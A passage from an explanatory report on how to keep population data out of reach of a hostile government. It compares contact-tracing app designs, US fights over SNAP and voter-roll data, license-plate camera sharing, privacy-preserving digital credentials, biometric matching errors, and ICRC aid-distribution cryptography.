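So sector-specific identifiers are most useful in files with little other identifying information, such as a research extract with only a birth year. In a benefits register, which needs names and addresses, they will barely hinder a government that has decided to join the files. But they do stop casual browsing across agencies, and they require someone to run a matching program, which is harder to pass off as routine than a lookup by number.

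### What police could get from contact-tracing apps

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments released apps to find people who had been near someone infected. The apps did much the same job but kept different data in different places, which came close to a natural experiment in where to store it.

Singapore's TraceTogether, released in March 2020, split its data between users' phones and the health ministry. Phones exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth, and each phone kept its own list of encounters for 25 days. The ministry held the key that linked the identifiers to registered users. Ministers had told the public that officials would use the data only for contact tracing. But in January 2021 the government told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, and a minister disclosed that they had used this power in a murder investigation. Parliament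 then passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

Luca, a private app that many German states bought, replaced paper guest lists in restaurants and bars. It encrypted guests' contact details so that a health office could read them only after the venue had also released them. This split the data by function between two holders, the health office and the venue, and either could have refused. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who had fallen after leaving a restaurant. At their request, the local health office obtained the guest list. According to the app's operator, it did so by simulating an infection. The police then contacted 21 possible witnesses. German law allowed such lists to be used only for infection control, and prosecutors later acknowledged that there was no legal basis for this use. The encryption worked as designed,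 but the health office agreed to help the police, and the restaurant had no reason to suspect anything.

A group of mostly European academics designed DP-3T to leave nothing worth requesting on the server, and Apple and Google built a similar design into their phones in May 2020. Each phone creates a new random key every day and uses it to calculate identifiers that change every 10 to 20 minutes. It broadcasts these identifiers and records those it receives from other phones. A user who tests positive can upload their own daily keys, but not the list of identifiers their phone has received. Every other phone downloads the keys, recalculates the identifiers, checks them against its own list and notifies only its owner of a match.

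| System | What police could get | What police could not get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TraceTogether | A user's encounters from the past 25 days, with the other users identified | Locations, which the app did not record, and encounters with people who didn't use it |
| Luca | Names and contact details of a venue's guests, with the help of the health office and the venue | Readable lists from the operator's server alone |
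| DP-3T and Apple–Google | Random keys of users who had reported an infection; from an unlocked phone, a list of random identifiers | A central list of users' contacts or whereabouts |

Germany offers the cleanest comparison because its official Corona-Warn-App, which used the Apple–Google design, ran at the same time as Luca and under the same police laws. No order from a detective in Mainz could have obtained a guest list from Corona-Warn-App's operators, because they didn't have one. In Singapore, who could read the encounter list mattered more than where it was stored.

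The on-device design still has gaps. Police could put a Bluetooth receiver beside a camera, wait for an infected person to upload their keys, and then work out when that person had walked past. Apple and Google could also change the design by updating the phones' operating systems. The main drawback was that public health officials could not see who had been exposed, so they could not telephone those people or study how the virus spread, and had to rely on users to act on a notification.

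### Food-aid records in the United States

American states provided a large test of splitting data by place in 2025 and 2026. They run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 42 million people buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, but each state decides which applicants are eligible and keeps the applications.

An executive order of March 2025 directed federal agencies to secure "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from state programs that receive federal money. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then demanded the names, birth dates, addresses, Social Security numbers and benefit amounts of everyone who had applied for or received SNAP since January 2020. In its guidance to the states, USDA (2025) criticized the existing arrangement, describing each state and payment processor as "a SNAP information silo", but a designer worried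 about capture might separate the data this way on purpose.

Their argument for joining the files has some merit, because no state can see on its own whether a person is also claiming benefits in another. Agriculture secretary Brooke Rollins said data from 28 states showed 186,000 dead people receiving benefits and 500,000 people receiving them more than once, according to OPB's *Trump administration says it will withhold SNAP from Democrat-led states* (2025). The refusing states replied that the government wanted a mass database for other purposes, including immigration enforcement.

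Compliance mostly followed party lines. NPR found that at least 27 states had handed over the data by October 2025, including most of those with Republican governors (carried by OPB as *At least 27 states turned over sensitive data about food stamp recipients*, 2025). The 28 states Rollins cited in December were those with Republican governors plus North Carolina. Two states didn't fit the pattern. According to WHYY's *What to know about the administration’s plan to withhold states’ money*, Nevada, with a Republican governor and a Democratic attorney general, both complied and sued, while Kansas, with a Democratic governor and a Republican attorney general, did neither.

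More than 20 states and the District of Columbia went to court in July 2025. USDA responded by warning that it would withhold money, up to $338 million per quarter in California's case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion to Enforce* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney blocked USDA in October 2025 from withholding the money. In November USDA sent a new demand, which now listed immigration status, income and assets. In February 2026 the judge also blocked penalties for refusing the new demand.

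The judge based her decision on details of the food-aid law, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* summarizes. The law lets states disclose recipients' data to people directly connected with running assistance programs, but she found that it does not oblige them to. It also requires USDA and the states to agree on how to protect the data before USDA can demand access, and they had not agreed. Congress could change both rules.

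Nevada got no protection from the court because it had already handed everything over and no longer faced a penalty. The other states kept their files but are still fighting. Separate holders can support one another in court, but an opponent can also sue them one at a time. The federal government has filed separate suits for the data against Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, and in August 2026 a judge declined to stop them, according to Mealey's *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026). A judge has since paused the Michigan case until the California court rules, Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling* reports.

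The states' files were also less separate than they looked, because states rely on outside companies to process payments. In May 2025 one of these companies, FIS, told its state clients that it understood it had to give USDA the data and asked them to confirm their consent within days, according to an email described by Michigan Public (2025). Washington State sued FIS in July. The company then indicated that it had no plans to hand over the data unless state officials told it to, according to *WA sues contractor to prevent sharing of food stamp data with feds* (Goldstein-Street, 2025). Without Washington's objection, a single contractor might have supplied the records of several states, even if their governors opposed it.

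### Voter rolls

The Justice Department's demands for voter rolls met wider resistance. By 10 November 2026, at least 48 states and the District of Columbia had received a request for their complete lists, according to the *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025) from the Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposes the demands. At least 16 states supplied the complete lists, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. Most of the others gave only the public version or nothing. The State Democracy Research Initiative notes that they cited both their own privacy laws and federal ones.

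The department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia. Courts have dismissed 28 of the 31 cases, and the department settled with Oklahoma. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the demands, siding with Michigan, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*.

These rulings did not depend on which party had appointed the judge. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* reports that, as of mid-October, Republican presidents had appointed the judges in 12 of the 26 cases with final rulings, and Trump had appointed eight of those 12 judges. The department first relied on federal election laws, which require states to keep accurate voter lists but give the department little power to collect them. It then turned to a 1960 civil rights law about preserving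 election records. Judges found that this law covers documents such as registration forms, not lists that a state compiles itself, and that the department had not properly explained why it needed the data.

Some Republican officials refused as well. Idaho's secretary of state, Phil McGrane, rejected the demand in February 2026, noting that three federal courts had already dismissed similar suits, according to Democracy Docket's *Even red states are defiantly rejecting DOJ’s demands for private voter data*. One refusal can make the next easier, an advantage of having many holders that is missed when each holder's odds of refusing are treated as independent.

 

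Money probably explains part of the difference from food aid. A governor who withheld SNAP records risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars, while a state that withheld its voter roll mainly risked a lawsuit. Many state officials also regard running elections as their own constitutional power.

For people in the states that complied, the split gave no protection. The Brennan Center reports that internal correspondence from summer 2026 confirmed the Justice Department was passing voter records to the Department of Homeland Security. Homeland Security was using them to attempt immigration enforcement with ELITE, the same Palantir application that draws addresses from health data. In October a federal judge struck down the policy of checking the rolls against immigration databases, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*. That ruling may not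 be final, since CBS News has also covered a Supreme Court decision allowing the use of a database to review voter rolls.

Data already in federal hands have been harder to protect. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge refused to block the federal health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. A state that still has its files can decline to send them and wait for the government to sue, but once the files have been sent, whoever objects to their use has to persuade a judge to intervene.

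### Separate holders that acted as one

Dutch municipalities kept separate registers in 1941, but they all answered to one inspectorate, and every one complied with the order to register Jews.

Flock Safety's license plate cameras show how local systems can merge without any such instruction. Police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations contract for their own cameras, and under Flock's terms the customer owns the data. But a department that wants to search cameras nationwide has to let other departments search its own. Each department gains a great deal from joining and gives up little that it values, so thousands of local decisions created a national search system without needing a vote in any legislature.

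In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said officers were worried about her safety. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and the departments there did not have to approve the search. Requiring officers to log a reason does little to prevent misuse, since a word as general as "investigation" has been enough.

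Responsibility for a search like that is hard to assign. One department controls the camera that spots the car, another runs the search, and the company can point out that its customers own the data. Sania and colleagues argue that fragmented systems escape oversight because they are decentralized, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this risk. Cities still have some control, since they can end their contracts or switch off sharing, and several have done so.

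### When a split holds

The American states that refused had a law that let them do so, courts that enforced it, and leaders who wanted to use it. The law also supported refusal by the Mainz health office, but the office chose to help the police. A designer should therefore ask who appoints each proposed holder's head, who funds the holder, and what happens to an employee who refuses an order. An elected district council with its own revenue is a better candidate than an agency whose director a minister can dismiss, but a government can abolish the council and an invading army can replace it. Of the three designs, only keeping data on residents' own devices doesn't depend on officials refusing.

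The councils willing to resist must also be the ones that hold the minority's records. If most of the example city's minority lives in a district with a hostile council, nine friendly councils elsewhere will protect fewer than half of its 20,000 members. The city could instead keep the most revealing field, such as preferred language, with a body that members of the minority help to run, and leave addresses with the districts. A government would then need both sets of records, although it could still guess membership from names.

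A holder willing to refuse an agency's request may never get the chance if the agency has a standing connection to its data. When an agency has to ask for a file, somebody reads the request and can delay it, consult a lawyer or tell a journalist. With a permanent link, the data move unless somebody stops them, and the holder may not know that a search has taken place. The example city's nightly address feed has this problem. If the council refused an order, the national health service would still have every address already sent. The city could end the feed and answer requests about individual patients instead, but this would mean more returned letters and more work for clerks.

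The same check applies to suppliers. If one company hosts all ten district files and its engineers can open any of them, the city in effect has a single register, because a government can go to the company instead of the districts.

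## Proving identity without building a central file

If residents keep their data on their own phones or cards, protecting it doesn't depend on an official refusing an order. But the person behind the counter must be able to trust what the phone or card shows without looking the resident up in a register. Digital credentials make this possible. A credential is a set of facts about a person that an organization, the issuer, has signed with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed it and whether it has been changed since.

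### A credential, step by step

Suppose the example city's swimming pools charge less to people on benefits. Residents currently present a benefits card, and the visit log records who swam where and when. With a credential, the same check has five steps.

1. Issue: The resident's phone creates a private key inside a tamper-resistant chip, and a matching public key. The benefits office checks who she is and signs a credential containing her name, birth date, address, entitlement and the public key.
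2. Storage: She keeps the credential on her phone, in an app called a wallet.
3. Presentation: The pool's reader asks about her entitlement and sends a random number. If she agrees, the phone sends that one fact and signs the number with its private key, so a copy of the credential on another phone would fail.
4. Checking: The reader checks the credential with the office's public key, and the signed number with the phone's public key.
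5. Revocation: If she loses her entitlement, the office adds the credential to a list of canceled ones, which the readers download.

| Step | What the benefits office learns | What the pool learns | What others could learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | Everything in the credential | Nothing | The wallet's supplier learns that the phone has an active wallet |
| Storage | Nothing new | Nothing | Anyone who can unlock the phone can read the credential |
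| Presentation | Nothing | That a customer is entitled to the lower price | A camera at the door still records her face |
| Checking | Nothing, if the reader works offline | That the credential is genuine | Nothing |
| Revocation | Whose credential it canceled | Whether this credential is on the list | Anyone can count the canceled credentials |

The reader also needs the office's genuine public key. Without it, an impostor could sign credentials that look valid, as Hobson, France and colleagues point out in *Trustchain* (2023).

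### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

The office's signature covers the whole credential, so the phone can't just delete the address before sending it. The usual solution is for the office to sign a scrambled version of each fact. It picks a long random string for each one, called a salt, and calculates:

*digest = H(salt, field name, value)*

H is a hash function, a one-way calculation like the one behind Austria's sector identifiers. The office signs the list of digests and gives the phone the values and salts. At the pool, the phone sends the signed list and only the entitlement's value and salt. The reader recalculates the digest from these and checks that it is in the list. Proving one fact from a credential without revealing the others is called selective disclosure.

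The salts prevent guessing. Without them, the pool's computer could hash all of the about 29,200 possible birth dates over 80 years and find the match. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) notes that even with salts, the list shows how many facts the credential contains. If only refugees have an extra field, its presence reveals their status. The office can avoid this by giving every credential the same number of fields.

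Selective disclosure doesn't stop tracking, because the list of digests, the office's signature and the phone's public key are the same on every visit. If the pool and the library both save these values, they can tell that the same person visited both. Once she gives her name to either one, they can attach it to all her other visits.

A credential is unlinkable if nobody can recognize two uses as coming from the same person. One approach is to issue single-use copies, each with its own salts, key and signature. A resident who proves something twice a week needs 104 copies a year, so the office would sign about 83 million a year for 800,000 residents aged 16 or over. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) adds that phones must keep track of used copies and fetch new ones, which may be inconvenient.

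Single-use copies stop the pool and the library from comparing their records, but the benefits office can still record which signature it gave to whom. If the pool hands over the signatures it has collected, the office can identify who made each visit. In the example city, the same government runs the office and the pool, so this protection depends on the government choosing not to combine their records.

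### Proofs that even the issuer cannot trace

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, the phone knows a secret number *x* and has published *y = gˣ*, in a number system where working back from *y* to *x* is infeasible. It proves that it knows *x* as follows:

1. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends *t = gʳ*.
2. The reader sends a random number *c*.
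3. The phone replies with *s = r + cx*.
4. The reader checks that *gˢ = t × yᶜ*.

Someone who didn't know the secret *x* could not reliably answer an unpredictable challenge *c*. Yet the exchange doesn't help the reader find *x*, because anyone could produce an equally convincing record of it by choosing the response *s* and the challenge *c* first and then calculating a *t* that fits.

Anonymous credentials build on this idea. The phone disguises the office's signature with a fresh random number, then proves that the disguised signature is valid and that the signed facts satisfy the request. The proof looks different on every visit, and even the office can't tell whose credential produced it. A hostile government that later seizes the records of both the office and the pool can't use the proofs to name past visitors.

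A camera, a bank payment or the phone's network address can identify someone even if their credential does not name them. The facts the credential proves can also identify them if few people share those facts.

### Checks that contact the issuer

An operator can undo these protections by having the reader check with the issuer on each visit that the credential is still valid. At two checks per resident a week, the benefits office would receive about 83 million records a year of where residents had been. The office could also turn someone away on the spot. In 2025 civil liberties groups and security specialists, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), campaigned against such designs under the slogan "No Phone Home".

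Downloading the whole list of canceled credentials avoids the problem. The list needs only one bit per credential, so a list for 1,000,000 credentials takes up 125 kilobytes. If residents use single-use copies, each copy needs its own place on the list, because a shared place would link them. The list then grows to about 10 megabytes, which is still small enough to download every night. However, a canceled credential keeps working until the next download.

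India's Aadhaar system checks identity against a central database, which holds fingerprints, iris scans and photographs for more than a billion people, each with a 12-digit number. A shop handing out subsidized food can send a customer's number and fingerprint to the database, which returns a yes or a no. The authority that runs the database therefore learns that a check took place, even if it doesn't learn what the customer was collecting. In 2018 India's Supreme Court cut the time the authority could keep records of these checks from five years to six months. A newer phone app lets people share selected details, but the central database remains.

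*A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture* (Goodell and Aste, 2019) criticizes Aadhaar for its central control points, security risks and surveillance. The database also hasn't reliably prevented fraud. Mole and colleagues describe a software patch, sold cheaply through WhatsApp groups, that let people generate unauthorized Aadhaar numbers in 2018 without the biometric checks. They also report that administrative errors in India cut people off from essential services, and that some died as a result.

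Aadhaar does have two advantages over a wallet. People don't need a phone, and the authority can check whether someone is trying to enroll twice.

### The European and Swiss wallets

EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. According to *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), the wallet will at first store only a digital identity card, and other credentials will follow. The wallet uses salted hashes, and the technical framework recommends single-use copies of credentials.

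The same law requires that issuers be unable to track how people use their credentials, and that the wallet support unlinkability where a service doesn't need to know who someone is. In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Jan Camenisch, Anja Lehmann and Anna Lysyanskaya, told the European Commission that its design fell short of these requirements and recommended anonymous credentials.

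As Rufini and Visconti (2026) explain in *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*, the EUDI Wallet framework acknowledges that salted hashes can't fully prevent an issuer and a service from linking a person's visits. It relies on organizational measures and audits to deter this. That may work against a company that fears a fine, but a hostile government could cancel the audits.

The Commission had practical reasons for its choice. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) rates the wallet's main format as mature, with pilots involving more than 550 companies and public authorities, while the standards for a leading type of anonymous credential are still drafts. The secure chips in phones also support only a few kinds of signature. This has been less of an obstacle since 2024, when the cryptographers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat showed how a phone could produce a zero-knowledge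 proof about an ordinary signature in about 1.2 seconds.

Unlinkability can also make fraud easier. Rufini and Visconti imagine an employer who asks for an identity card and a university degree. Alice presents her own card with Bob's degree, as if both were hers. Because each credential has its own key, the employer can't tell that they come from different phones. The attack worked against the Commission's reference software with two Android phones, and the whole exchange typically took less than 0.2 seconds.

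Rufini and Visconti propose that an issuer certify, without seeing the credentials themselves, that a set of fresh keys came from the same chip. This avoids giving each person a single permanent key, which would make every visit traceable. The employer checks one more signature, which takes about 0.42 milliseconds. Designers should look for a remedy of this kind before accepting that preventing fraud requires tracking.

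The EU wallet is also meant to reject requests for data that a service has not registered to ask for. But there is currently no plan to let websites show the purpose of a request in the wallet, so a user asked for her address may have no good way to judge whether the service needs it.

Switzerland has chosen a similar design for its e-ID. In 2021 about 64% of voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue e-IDs. In September 2025, 50.4% approved a free, voluntary version that the state issues and people store on their phones. At the time of the vote, the government expected to launch it in summer 2026 at the earliest. It planned to start with salted hashes and single-use copies of each credential, so a Swiss issuer and a service could also link a person's visits if they worked together.

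Goodell and Aste have a more basic objection to putting all of a person's credentials under one identity. They argue that if someone can prove a link between two facts or transactions, others can force that person to reveal it. A police officer who makes a resident unlock her wallet bypasses the cryptography. Goodell and Aste would let people have several unrelated identities. This seems right for libraries and public transport, where nobody needs to know whether two visitors are the same person. For benefits, the city does need to know whether two claimants are the same person, so that it can stop people from claiming twice.

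### Checking one face or searching a million

A phone's signature shows that the phone is present, but its owner may not be. To check that the owner is there, an office may compare the visitor's face or fingerprint with a stored biometric template. A one-to-one check compares the visitor with the template of the person she says she is. That template can be stored on her own card, so the check doesn't require a central file. A one-to-many search compares an unknown face with a whole gallery and returns the likely matches, even if the person never gave a name.

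The example city currently does one-to-one checks, but it stores all the templates centrally, so a software change would let it search them. Suppose the city also gives cards to children and so has 1,000,000 photographs. If *p* is the chance that two different people falsely match and *N* is the number of photographs, then:

*average number of false matches = N × p*

*chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

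With one false match per million comparisons, a one-to-one check wrongly accepts one impostor in a million. A search of a gallery of one million people returns one wrong person on average and has a 63% chance of returning at least one. If the person in the picture isn't in the gallery, every match is wrong.

An average rate may also hide large differences between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that, in one-to-one checks, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

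Courts can limit the damage from mistaken face matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue the detective who had him arrested for check fraud after a face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Prosecutors had already dropped the charges because the man had shown he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the check.

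A hostile government may not mind the errors. Suppose it loads photographs of the 20,000 minority members onto a handheld device and scans 1,000 people in the street, about 20 of whom belong to the minority. Assume the device recognizes all 20. Each of the other 980 has about a 2% chance of falsely matching one of the photographs, so the device also flags about 19 people wrongly. Roughly half the people it flags would belong to the minority, compared with one in 50 if police stopped people at random.

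### Photographs taken for another purpose

Governments already have large collections of face photographs from passports, visas and driver's licenses. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that an FBI unit could search, or request searches of, more than 411 million photographs. Most were of people who had applied for travel documents or driver's licenses, and the license photographs came from 16 states.

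ICE's Mobile Fortify app shows how technology for border checks can also be used for street searches. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes this reuse of face recognition. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app shows agents a person's biographical details and whether the person has an order of removal. The app has made mistakes, and agents have used it on American citizens.

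The number of users may grow greatly. Internal documents describe a second app, the ICE Task Force Module, which the agency plans to offer to more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states. It would search 250 million images (Raw Story, *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition*, 2026). NPR reported that some local police already had access to an ICE face recognition app by June 2026 (Anderson, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026). Nate Wessler of the ACLU told 404 Media that the system stores data for 15 years.

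People can replace a card or a phone number, but not a face. The example city could limit the danger by storing each resident's face template on their card and deleting the central copy. It would also have to delete the photographs, because software can compute new templates from them in a few hours. Even then, a hostile national government might use its passport photographs, as Moscow's police did with Sfera.

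### Rohingya refugees and the list sent to Myanmar

More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army began a campaign of killings and arson in August 2017. The following year, the UN refugee agency UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering them. Those who registered received a card that they needed to get aid.

Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had passed data from this registration to the government of Myanmar, which the refugees had fled, so that it could decide who was eligible to return. Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, along with photographs, thumbprints and other personal details.

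Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about what officials had told them. Almost all said nobody had mentioned any use of their data beyond access to aid. Their printed receipts recorded consent to share the data with Myanmar, but were in English, which only three of them could read. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said its staff had explained the purposes and obtained consent. Even if they had, a family that needs food is hardly free to refuse registration if it believes it must register to get food.

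UNHCR shared the data with its partner, which sent them on, with no thief or invader involved. Encryption would not have prevented this, since the partner was supposed to be able to read the files. It would have been better to store templates on the refugees' own cards and leave fingerprints out of the shared file, so that the partner had less to send.

### Distributing aid from a card

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a similar rule. Under its 2019 biometrics policy, templates should be stored on a device the recipient holds whenever possible. For *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023) worked with the ICRC for more than a year to design a way to distribute food and other goods under such rules.

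A registration desk decides what a household is entitled to, for example five bags of rice a month, and loads this onto one or more smart cards. All the cards of one household contain the same secret. When someone asks for aid, the card calculates a tag for the current round:

*tag = F(household secret, round number)*

F produces output that looks random to anyone without the secret. The distribution station receives the tag and the entitlement, but no name. If another member of the household comes in the same round, that person's card produces the same tag and the station refuses the second claim. Next month's tag looks unrelated, so the station can't use the tags to follow a household over time. The card also rejects requests for past rounds, which prevents a dishonest station from using it to recreate old tags.

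To cancel a card, the desk publishes a blocklist of random-looking codes, and the card checks whether it is on the list. Auditors need to know that the goods went to real recipients, so each card signs its entitlement in a sealed form called a commitment. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the total, so an auditor can check that the station was authorized to give out, say, 5,000 bags without learning how many each household received.

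The cryptography is fast enough to use while people queue for aid. With 512 entries on the blocklist, a distribution takes less than five seconds on a smart card. Wang and colleagues' smartphone version finishes within seconds even with 1,024 blocked households. A follow-up paper, *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024), presents a system that lets recipients spend a budget at different vendors instead of collecting a fixed set of goods.

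The design has limits. The registration desk still collects the information it needs to decide who is eligible, and a hostile group could seize those files. All the smart cards contain the same signing key, so someone who extracted it from one card could forge others. If there are several distribution stations, they have to exchange lists of tags or assign each household to one station. An armed group can also force people to hand over what they have collected. But a group that captured a distribution station would find a list of random tags instead of the list of names that many existing systems keep.

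### Finding double registrations without a readable gallery

Wang and colleagues assume that nobody registers twice. Leaving templates with recipients can't enforce this, because someone who wants a second card will not bring the first one. To catch duplicates, the office has to compare each new applicant with everyone already registered, which normally requires a gallery of their templates.

*Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, designed with the ICRC, that makes this comparison without giving either party a readable gallery. The parties are the local registration station and the biometric provider, which could be at the ICRC's headquarters in Switzerland. The only result is a single bit, which tells the station whether the person is already registered but not who they are.

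EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions. The one they recommend for large programs uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that remain encrypted. The station holds the encrypted templates and the provider holds the key. When someone applies, the station calculates how much the new scan differs from each stored template. It splits each result into two random-looking parts, and the station and the provider run a joint calculation that reveals only whether any difference is small enough to count as a match.

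| Version | Where the templates are | Cost of checking one applicant | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret sharing | Each party holds a random-looking part of every template | 39 seconds and 0.93 GiB of data, for 1,000 people and two irises | Too expensive for large programs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted at the station, with the key at the provider | 4.4 seconds and 155 MiB, for about 8,000 people and four fingerprints | Needs a good connection |
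| Trusted hardware | In a protected part of the station's processor | Under 0.05 seconds and 1 KiB, for about 8,000 people | Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware |

Accuracy is a problem even for a small program. If single scans falsely match once in 10,000 comparisons, a new applicant to a program with 10,000 people has a 63% chance of wrongly matching someone. Janus therefore requires several scans to match. If the errors are independent, requiring both irises to match reduces the false match rate to one in 100 million, and the chance of wrongly turning away an applicant to about one in 10,000. EdalatNejad and colleagues took error rates from existing technology and tested speed with random data, so they didn't measure accuracy on real people.

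If armed men capture the station, the provider can stop answering its queries. Even a yes-or-no answer can endanger someone who denies having worked with a foreign organization, a danger Afghans faced after the Taliban seized biometric devices. This protection works only if the provider is out of the captors' reach and notices the capture in time. The station also briefly holds each new scan in readable form and has to delete it.

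The example city would struggle to copy this. If the time and data needed grow in proportion to the number of people, checking one applicant against 1,000,000 residents with four fingerprints would take about nine minutes on a single processor core and roughly 20 gigabytes of data. About 1% of honest applicants would wrongly match someone. The city could shorten the wait with more processors and reduce the errors by checking more fingers, but it would have a harder time finding a second party that the national government can't command. The ICRC has offices in many countries and legal immunity from demands for its data, while a city's two departments probably have neither.

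A simpler option may be to avoid biometrics altogether. Woodruff and colleagues suggest that a code may work well enough for refugees collecting food and cash, and carry less risk than an iris scan. The city already knows its residents' names and addresses, so double claims may cost it less than preventing them would.

### What credentials leave unsolved

Even when people use a wallet, the issuer still has a register. The benefits office needs names, addresses and bank accounts to pay people, and a hostile government could take those records. Credentials mainly prevent new records of where people go and what they prove. They could replace the example city's visit log, but they wouldn't hide the 20,000 members of the minority from someone who already had the register.

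Credentials may also increase how often people have to identify themselves. If a document takes a clerk several minutes to check, a business asks for it only with good reason, but a website might ask every visitor for a credential that a phone can present in a second. AI adds to this pressure because it can impersonate people at scale. Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis*, expect governments to respond with central identity checks, which could endanger democracy. They note that no technical barrier stops Estonia's government from using its widely admired digital identity system as it chooses, even illegally.

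The city can resist some of this by accepting paper proof everywhere and not asking for a credential where it asks for nothing today. This costs money because someone has to staff the counter. The paper option also has to be a real alternative that other residents use, because if only members of a frightened minority join the paper queue, joining it identifies them.

A government can also repress people by refusing or canceling their credentials. Myanmar did this with paper documents. Its 1982 citizenship law left most Rohingya without citizenship, and officials later pressed them to accept cards that didn't recognize them as citizens. With digital credentials, a government that had a list of a minority's 20,000 members could cancel all their credentials in an afternoon, and they would find out when a pharmacy or bank turned them away. Unlinkability doesn't prevent this, because the issuer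 knows whose credential it is canceling.

The public revocation list may at least give some warning. If the city normally cancels 300 credentials a week, anyone who downloads the list would notice if it canceled 20,000. They couldn't tell who was affected, but they could ask the city to explain. Pharmacies and food banks could agree in advance to keep accepting credentials canceled in a mass revocation until a court had reviewed it. This would let some fraud through, and it would work only while they could safely ignore the list.

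## Limiting what can be asked of data that must exist

The example city has to keep a benefits register, but it can limit what staff can search for, how many records they can open, and whose approval they need first. These limits are weakest when they are settings an administrator can change in a minute, and strongest when they depend on people the government can't command.

### Access rights, logs and quotas

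Access rights determine who can open which records. If each of the city's 600 caseworkers could open only the files of their own clients (about 1,700 people per caseworker), a caseworker helping a militia couldn't look up a family assigned to someone else. The restriction would barely hinder a new government, because one administrator could remove it.

Many systems also require and log a reason for each search. Reasons as vague as those in Flock's logs defeat the purpose. Automatic checks can also fail, as when the US tax agency used a faulty address check on requests from immigration officials. Forged paperwork can look genuine, too. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

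A log is more useful if someone outside the city can check it. Suppose the city publishes a hash of each day's log and the number of lookups. If it later changes an entry, the hash will no longer match. If it stops logging, the published total will fall, and people can ask why 600 caseworkers appear to have opened no files that day. Estonia lets residents see online which agencies have looked them up in several state registers, and those residents may know whether a search made sense.

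A quota limits how many records an account can open. At 200 lookups a day, one account would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to copy the whole register. But if a new government orders all 600 caseworkers to use their full quotas, they finish in a little over eight days. If the government already has the classifier's list of 25,800 names, one account can look them all up in 129 days. The quota also has to count records, not searches, since a single search on preferred language could return most of the minority.

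An administrator can bypass the quota by copying the database files, which involves no lookups. Administrators copy these files every night for backups, so an export "for maintenance" would look routine.

The city could make such copies useless by encrypting every record and keeping the key in a tamper-resistant chip that decrypts only a limited number of records a day. Phones similarly limit guesses at a passcode. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write and sign software that would remove this limit from the locked iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. The FBI then withdrew because an outside firm had found another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. The supplier of a city's benefits software would probably find it harder to refuse such an order.

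### Comparing two lists without showing them

Some questions concern only the overlap between two lists. A pension office might want to know which of 3,000 people who died last year are still receiving benefits. Normally one office would send its whole list to the other. Private set intersection reveals the overlap and hides the other entries. One common version has three steps:

1. The pension office turns each name and birth date *x* into a number *H(x)*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the results.
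2. The benefits office raises these numbers to its own secret power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also sends *H(y)ᵇ* for every resident *y* in its register, in random order.
3. The pension office raises this second set to the power *a* and looks for numbers that appear in both sets.

A person on both lists produces a match because *(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ*. Everyone else's number looks random, since recovering the secret powers is infeasible.

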